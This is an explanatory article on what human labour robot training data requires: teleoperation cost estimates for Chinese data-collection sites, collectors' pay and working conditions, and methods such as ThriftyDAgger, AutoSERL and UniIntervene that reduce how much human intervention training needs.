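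In the *UniIntervene* tests (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), operators training a robot arm with HIL-SERL controlled 34.3% of its steps and only watched the rest. Operators spend a larger share of their time watching as the learner gets safer, which is why the estimate for a careful Pong player reached 110 days.

Discarded recordings can cost even more. SigmaLive's *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job*, a Reuters investigation, describes a training centre where a novice might get one usable movement out of 300 attempts and an experienced trainer one out of 50. Potter (2026) points out in *How to Train Your Robot* that teleoperators often can't feel what the robot is touching, which makes delicate work clumsy. In 钛媒体's *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”*, a set of interviews with Chinese data collectors, the head of a data-collection team says that one wrong setting made several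 hundred hours of recordings worthless.

### A budget for one usable hour

insidecm, in *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*, a 2026 newsletter article, estimates the cost of teleoperated data in China from company filings, press visits and its own assumptions. Collectors earn 21 to 26 yuan an hour. One manufacturer's humanoid robots sold for an average of 308,100 yuan in 2025, which comes to 281 yuan a day over an assumed life of three years.

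With an eight-hour shift at 25 yuan an hour, an operator and a robot together cost 200 + 281 = 481 yuan a day. The capture cost of a usable hour is then

481 × 60 / (usable minutes per day)

Estimates of usable minutes per day vary widely. In *时薪45元，“数据零工”来了！数据采集正在走向全民众包* (张, 2026), an executive at the retailer JD.com said that eight hours of teleoperation had produced one usable hour a year earlier. A reporter who visited a site run by the robot maker AgiBot in 2025 saw one station record about 200 clips a day, or about 36 minutes at the 10.7-second average length of AgiBot's published clips. But if the site had 100 robots throughout, its total output over roughly nine months averaged only 6.6 minutes per robot per day.

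| Usable minutes per robot per day | Operator (yuan) | Robot (yuan) | Capture cost per usable hour (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (JD.com executive) | 200 | 281 | 481 |
| 36 (one busy AgiBot station) | 333 | 469 | 802 |
| 6.6 (average for the whole AgiBot site) | 1,818 | 2,558 | 4,376 |

The middle figure is about $120. None of the three includes rent, management, checking or labelling. According to insidecm, such data sells for 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour, so a site that runs like the last row loses money on every hour of data. The low average may reflect breakdowns, rebuilt scenes and the months when the site was starting up, or AgiBot may have recorded more than it disclosed. Either way, idle time affects the cost far more than any plausible change in wages.

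The robot costs more than the operator in every row because Chinese operators earn so little. At $20 an hour, an operator would cost almost four times as much as the robot.

Preparing the data is a separate cost, and the best available figure is for footage of people, not robot recordings. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* puts preparation at 500 to 700 yuan an hour, compared with about 100 yuan for capture. Both numbers come from one unnamed expert who spoke to the newsletter ChinaTalk, so they are weak evidence. If they are right, capture is only 13% to 17% of the combined cost.

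The capture figure is at least plausible. One collector in the 钛媒体 interviews earned 120 yuan for a day shift that had to yield at least three usable hours, or up to 40 yuan per usable hour. Equipment, recruitment and management could account for the rest. The preparation figure is harder to reconcile with prices. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026), an article on the trade in first-person video, reports that data collected without a robot sells for 100 to 300 yuan an hour. Sellers at that price must either prepare their footage much less thoroughly or lose money.

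Robot recordings probably need less preparation than films of people, because a robot logs its own movements, while software has to estimate a person's hand positions from the film. If robot recordings needed as much preparation, the 802 yuan in the middle row would rise to between 1,302 and 1,502 yuan.

### Who does the work

Chinese companies and local governments have built much of this industry around teleoperation centres. By the end of June 2026, China had more than 70 training grounds for robots, with over 40 more planned or under construction, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). One in Beijing has nearly 200 trainers for 100 robots (Hou, 2026, in *DO ANDROIDS DREAM OF DOMESTIC FEATS?*). Another, in Wuhan, has 40 trainers and produces more than 20,000 usable pieces of data a day (Xinhua, *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan*, 2026). That is more than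 500 per trainer, but we can't convert it into hours without knowing how long the recordings are.

The work is repetitive in other countries too. *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a teleoperator who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee.

A 26-year-old teleoperator in Beijing told 钛媒体 that she works for 45 minutes and then rests for 15. She can record 200 examples of an easy task in an afternoon, while a hard one, such as stuffing a soft pillow into its case, may take a week. She sometimes closes the gripper on nothing without meaning to, and she noticed that the trained robot's gripper twitches the same way, so unconscious habits get into the data along with the skill.

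Handheld grippers let people record demonstrations without a robot. A collector performs the task while holding two devices that are shaped like a robot's gripper and record their own movement. Companies advertise this work at around 20 yuan an hour or 200 yuan a day (The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human-collected training data*). One collector earned 120 yuan a day for an eight-hour shift, wearing a headset and a battery backpack. He had to vary the clothes, the room and the camera angle, and reviewers rejected clips with poor lighting or sloppy movements. His shoulders, wrists and neck ached. He left after a month, and many of his colleagues left within two weeks.

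Head-mounted cameras are lighter and cheaper, and they let people collect data during their ordinary work. A garment factory in 易's article pays its sewing workers an extra 10 yuan an hour to wear one. A woman in Shandong earns 20 yuan an hour for filming her housework six hours a day (Rest of World). JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours of data in two years from 100,000 employees and 500,000 other people. In the United States, Micro1 and its competitors hire thousands of contract workers around the world to film household tasks (KQ2).

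Advertised pay can be misleading, because companies often pay only for usable hours and collectors earn nothing for discarded recordings. In August 2026, staff at a launch event for the data company Mifeng told 张 that its platform would pay 45 yuan an hour. By November, according to 易, the basic rate was 20 yuan per usable hour, and collectors reached 45 only with daily bonuses. They also paid 19 to 39 yuan a day to rent the equipment. Someone who recorded two usable hours in a day at the basic rate would keep between 1 and 21 yuan after rent.

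Robot makers complained to Yicai that purchased data varies in quality and that collection sites lack the complexity of real factories (*China's Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck*, 2026). Adding new places and objects helps more than repeating old ones, so another hour of data from the same mock kitchen table may be worth much less than its price.

### When the robot asks for help

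Robot-gated methods try to reduce the time people spend watching. The robot runs alone until a rule detects possible trouble, and then a person takes over.

Zhang and Cho introduced SafeDAgger in 2016. A second network learns to predict whether the policy's action would differ from the expert's by more than a set threshold. If so, the expert takes control, and the method adds the expert's actions to the training data. In a car-racing simulator, with a program as the expert, SafeDAgger needed fewer expert labels than DAgger. But it can pass control back and forth many times when the difference stays near the threshold. LazyDAgger, a 2021 successor, returns control to the policy only once the difference is well below the threshold. This cut the number of switches by 60% on average in three simulated tasks.

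EnsembleDAgger, which Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer proposed in 2018, trains several networks on the same task. The learner may act only if the networks' average action is close to the expert's and their individual actions are close to one another. When the individual actions vary widely, an average close to the expert's action might be luck. The method was safer than other versions of DAgger on a simulated pendulum and running robot. But it saves little human time during training, because the comparison requires the expert's action at every step.

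ThriftyDAgger (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) needs no expert action to decide when to ask. It requests help in either of two situations:

- The state is novel, meaning that an ensemble of policies disagrees about what to do.
- The state is risky, meaning that a learned estimate of the chance of success is low.

The developer chooses how often people can help, and the method sets its thresholds to match. For help 1% of the time, it sets each threshold at the level that only 1% of recent states exceeded. The person hands control back when the robot's proposed action is close to their own and the risk has fallen.

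In a user study of ThriftyDAgger, ten people each supervised three robots while playing a memory game, which measured how much attention they had left. ThriftyDAgger improved the people's performance by 58% and the robots' by 80% compared with the next best method. These results are more useful than a count of interventions because they include the effect of interruptions on people.

Fleet-DAgger (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a method for assigning human help when there are more robots than people. It gives each robot a priority and assigns people to the robots with the highest. The best-performing version puts robots that have broken a safety constraint first, then ranks the rest by uncertainty and risk. The researchers measured return on human effort, which is roughly the fleet's total reward divided by the amount of human help. With 100 simulated robots, this return was up to 8.8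 times that of other assignment methods. They also tested the method on four real robot arms with two remote supervisors.

To estimate how many robots one person can serve, suppose each robot needs one minute of help every 20 minutes on average, and the person needs another 30 seconds each time to understand the situation. Each robot then takes up 1.5 of every 20 minutes, or 7.5% of the person's time. Thirteen robots would take up 97.5%, but long queues would form because requests arrive at irregular times. With eight robots, the person is busy 60% of the time and most requests get a quick response. Cutting the 30 seconds to ten would reduce the person's workload as much as making requests 22% less frequent.

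Queues are harmless if the robot can stop and wait. A robot holding a towel can, but a car in traffic sometimes can't, and a drone uses up its battery while it waits.

### Robots that don't know they need help

A robot that overestimates its own performance won't request help. Networks in an ensemble usually learn from the same data, so they can agree even when they are wrong. A learned estimate of success can also be wrong in the same situations as the policy. In the work on AutoSERL, Liu lists this as one of the main reasons people have to intervene in HIL-SERL. The critic overrates certain actions, and the policy keeps moving the arm away from its target.

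Failures that the robot doesn't recognise also bias the training data. Suppose 100 of a robot's next 1,000 runs will fail, and it recognises the trouble in 70 of them. People correct those 70, and the next policy learns from the corrections, but the other 30 produce none. After retraining, the robot may ask for help far less often, which looks like progress, while the failures it can't recognise continue as before.

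Human-gated supervision can catch these cases, but only if a person watches constantly. Checking some runs at random takes less of their time. If a person watched 50 of the 1,000 runs, they would see 1.5 of the 30 unrecognised failures on average, which is enough to show over time that a problem exists but not to provide many corrections. Where the result is easy to see, such as whether a plug is in its socket, a separate check at the end of each run is better, though it won't prevent the damage. For dangerous tasks, a robot's own request for help can therefore supplement a supervisor or an independent safety system, but shouldn't replace either.

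### Replacing the person who takes over

Several methods from 2026 automate the correction as well as the decision to intervene. AutoSERL needs only one demonstration. At each step it compares the arm's position with the nearest point in a section of the demonstrated path, and that section slides forward as the run continues. If the arm is more than 2 centimetres away, a motion planner brings it back to within 5 millimetres, unless that would mean going backwards. If the arm gets stuck near the object for 20 steps, it retreats to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. Once the robot completes a run with fewer than ten interventions, AutoSERL switches interventions off. When Liu left them on in a drawer-opening task, performance rose and then fell.

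After 8 to 45 minutes of training, AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 tests on each of six tasks, including plugging in a USB connector and hanging up a spoon. HIL-SERL, starting from 20 demonstrations, trained for as long or longer on five of the six tasks. On the plug task, AutoSERL's learner shortened the route from 99 steps in the demonstration to 54. The scene stayed the same in these comparisons, so they show how well the method learns one fixed arrangement.

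UniIntervene (June 2026) looks for a lack of progress instead of distance from a path. A value network estimates how close the robot is to success, from 0 to 1. The risk at step t is

R = (1 − Vₜ) · Σᵢ 0.9ⁱ · (0.005 − ΔVₜ₋ᵢ)

where ΔV is the change in value over one step and the sum covers the last eight steps. If the value has risen by less than 0.005 per step on average, with recent steps counting more, R is positive and the system takes over. It looks up a similar situation in a memory of past runs, retrieves a better state that the robot reached later in that run, and uses a separate policy to steer towards it.

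Over five tasks, the share of steps controlled by humans fell from 34.3% with HIL-SERL to 14.6%, a 57% reduction. The success rate rose from 81% to 88%, a relative increase of 8.6%. With 100 tests per method, that is seven more successes, which could be due to chance.

UniIntervene's value network and memory stay fixed while the policy improves, so their estimate of when it needs help can go out of date. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, October 2026) learns during training when the policy needs help. A scheduler chooses between the learner's policy, a controller that returns the arm to a demonstrated path, and a task-specific program that can, for example, reopen the gripper and retry a grasp. The scheduler incurs a small penalty for using either kind of help. It also regularly makes the policy act alone for a while and measures how far the arm progresses along the demonstrated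 path. This partly addresses the problem of misplaced confidence, because the test depends on the robot's actions rather than its confidence.

Lin and colleagues compared all these methods on five tasks:

| Method | Success | Steps under human control | What people supply beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% | Demonstrations |
| AutoSERL | 73.67% | 14.29% | One demonstration with two recovery points marked on it |
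| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% | Past runs, including interventions |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% | Demonstrations and a program for the task |

UniIntervene no longer had a higher success rate than HIL-SERL, though it still needed much less human control. AutoSERL did worse than in its own tests, partly because following a path doesn't correct every kind of mistake. After a failed grasp, it moved the empty gripper back to the path and carried on without the object.

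The amount of human control also depends heavily on the study. The same research group tested HIL-SERL on wiping a whiteboard with the same model of arm in June and October, and people controlled 30.5% of the steps in the June tests and 63.11% in the October ones. A percentage reduction in human control therefore depends as much on how readily the operator intervened in the comparison runs as on the new method.

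With UniIntervene++, a person controlled the arm for about 17 seconds of a 29-minute training run on the USB task. But the robot received help on 56% of all training steps, nearly all of it automatic. Most of what the operator used to contribute now comes from the task program. When Lin and colleagues removed the program on two tasks, success fell to zero. When they removed the path controller instead, success was about 50%.

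All three methods also leave people with work around the training itself. Liu used rewards that a person marked by hand, and someone has to replay the demonstration to choose the recovery points. None of the three studies presents a way to automate resetting the scene between attempts, which took up much of the two hours in Physical Intelligence's Ethernet experiment. UniIntervene and UniIntervene++ keep a person available to take over in unsafe situations. AutoSERL's demonstrated path avoids known obstacles but doesn't protect against a hand or a new object getting in the way.

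### Video and simulation instead of robot data

Videos of people working are cheap to collect because they need no robot, but they contain no robot actions. Software can estimate how the hands moved but not how hard they pressed, and a robot's hand differs from a human's in shape and strength.

EgoScale, a project on robot hands, used 20,854 hours of first-person video covering 6,015 tasks for pretraining. As EconoTimes summarises it, this raised the average success rate by 54% with a hand that can move in 22 independent ways. After another stage of training, in which people and robots performed matching tasks, the robot could learn to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration, with a success rate of up to 88%. The single demonstration is therefore what an additional task requires once the robot has had this shared training.

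NVIDIA's GR00T 2 used more than 400,000 hours of such video, and its average progress on 72 tasks rose from 50% to 70%, according to 易. Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told Rest of World that there isn't yet enough evidence that video and teleoperation will produce robots that work in arbitrary surroundings. The chief executive of Mifeng, which sells data collected without robots, told 张 that recordings from real robots are still essential for late-stage training.

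Simulation can replace more of the robot's practice, as it did for Angelis and colleagues' drone. Tasks that involve contact and soft objects are harder to simulate, and random exploration rarely solves them. MimicGen (2023) therefore starts with human demonstrations. It adapted the movements from about 200 demonstrations on simulated robots to new arrangements of objects, producing more than 50,000 demonstrations. The generated demonstrations add new positions but few new strategies, and someone still has to build the scenes and define success.

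Finding a simulator's errors still requires real robots, and in Morgan and colleagues' tests the simulator got a good deal wrong. The number of real demonstrations a simulated policy needs depends on how much the simulator differs from the robot, so it varies by task.

### Less work or different work?

Some of these methods do remove labour rather than shift it elsewhere, because a program corrects the robot in place of a person and can do so thousands of times. The saving depends on how often the program is reused. In the USB task, HIL-SERL would require about 15 minutes of human control over a 29-minute run. If an engineer needed eight hours to write the task program, it would have to replace the human in 32 such runs to save that much time. Writing it is therefore not worthwhile for one robot learning one task, but it is for a company that trains robots on the same task at many sites.

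Reducing joystick time also matters little if the operator must sit beside the robot anyway. Having one person supervise four or ten robots during training would help more, but the UniIntervene studies did not test this.

With human video, fewer people operate robots, but many more film themselves, and others check and annotate the results. In one phone-based system, contributors trim and validate their own clips before uploading them (Yang (2026), in *AoE*). At 20 yuan an hour, JD.com's planned 10 million hours of video would cost 200 million yuan in pay. Preparing all of it at 500 to 700 yuan an hour would cost another 5 to 7 billion yuan, or roughly $740 million to $1 billion. No company is likely to pay that for routine footage, so the plan depends on automating most of the preparation or discarding most of the video.
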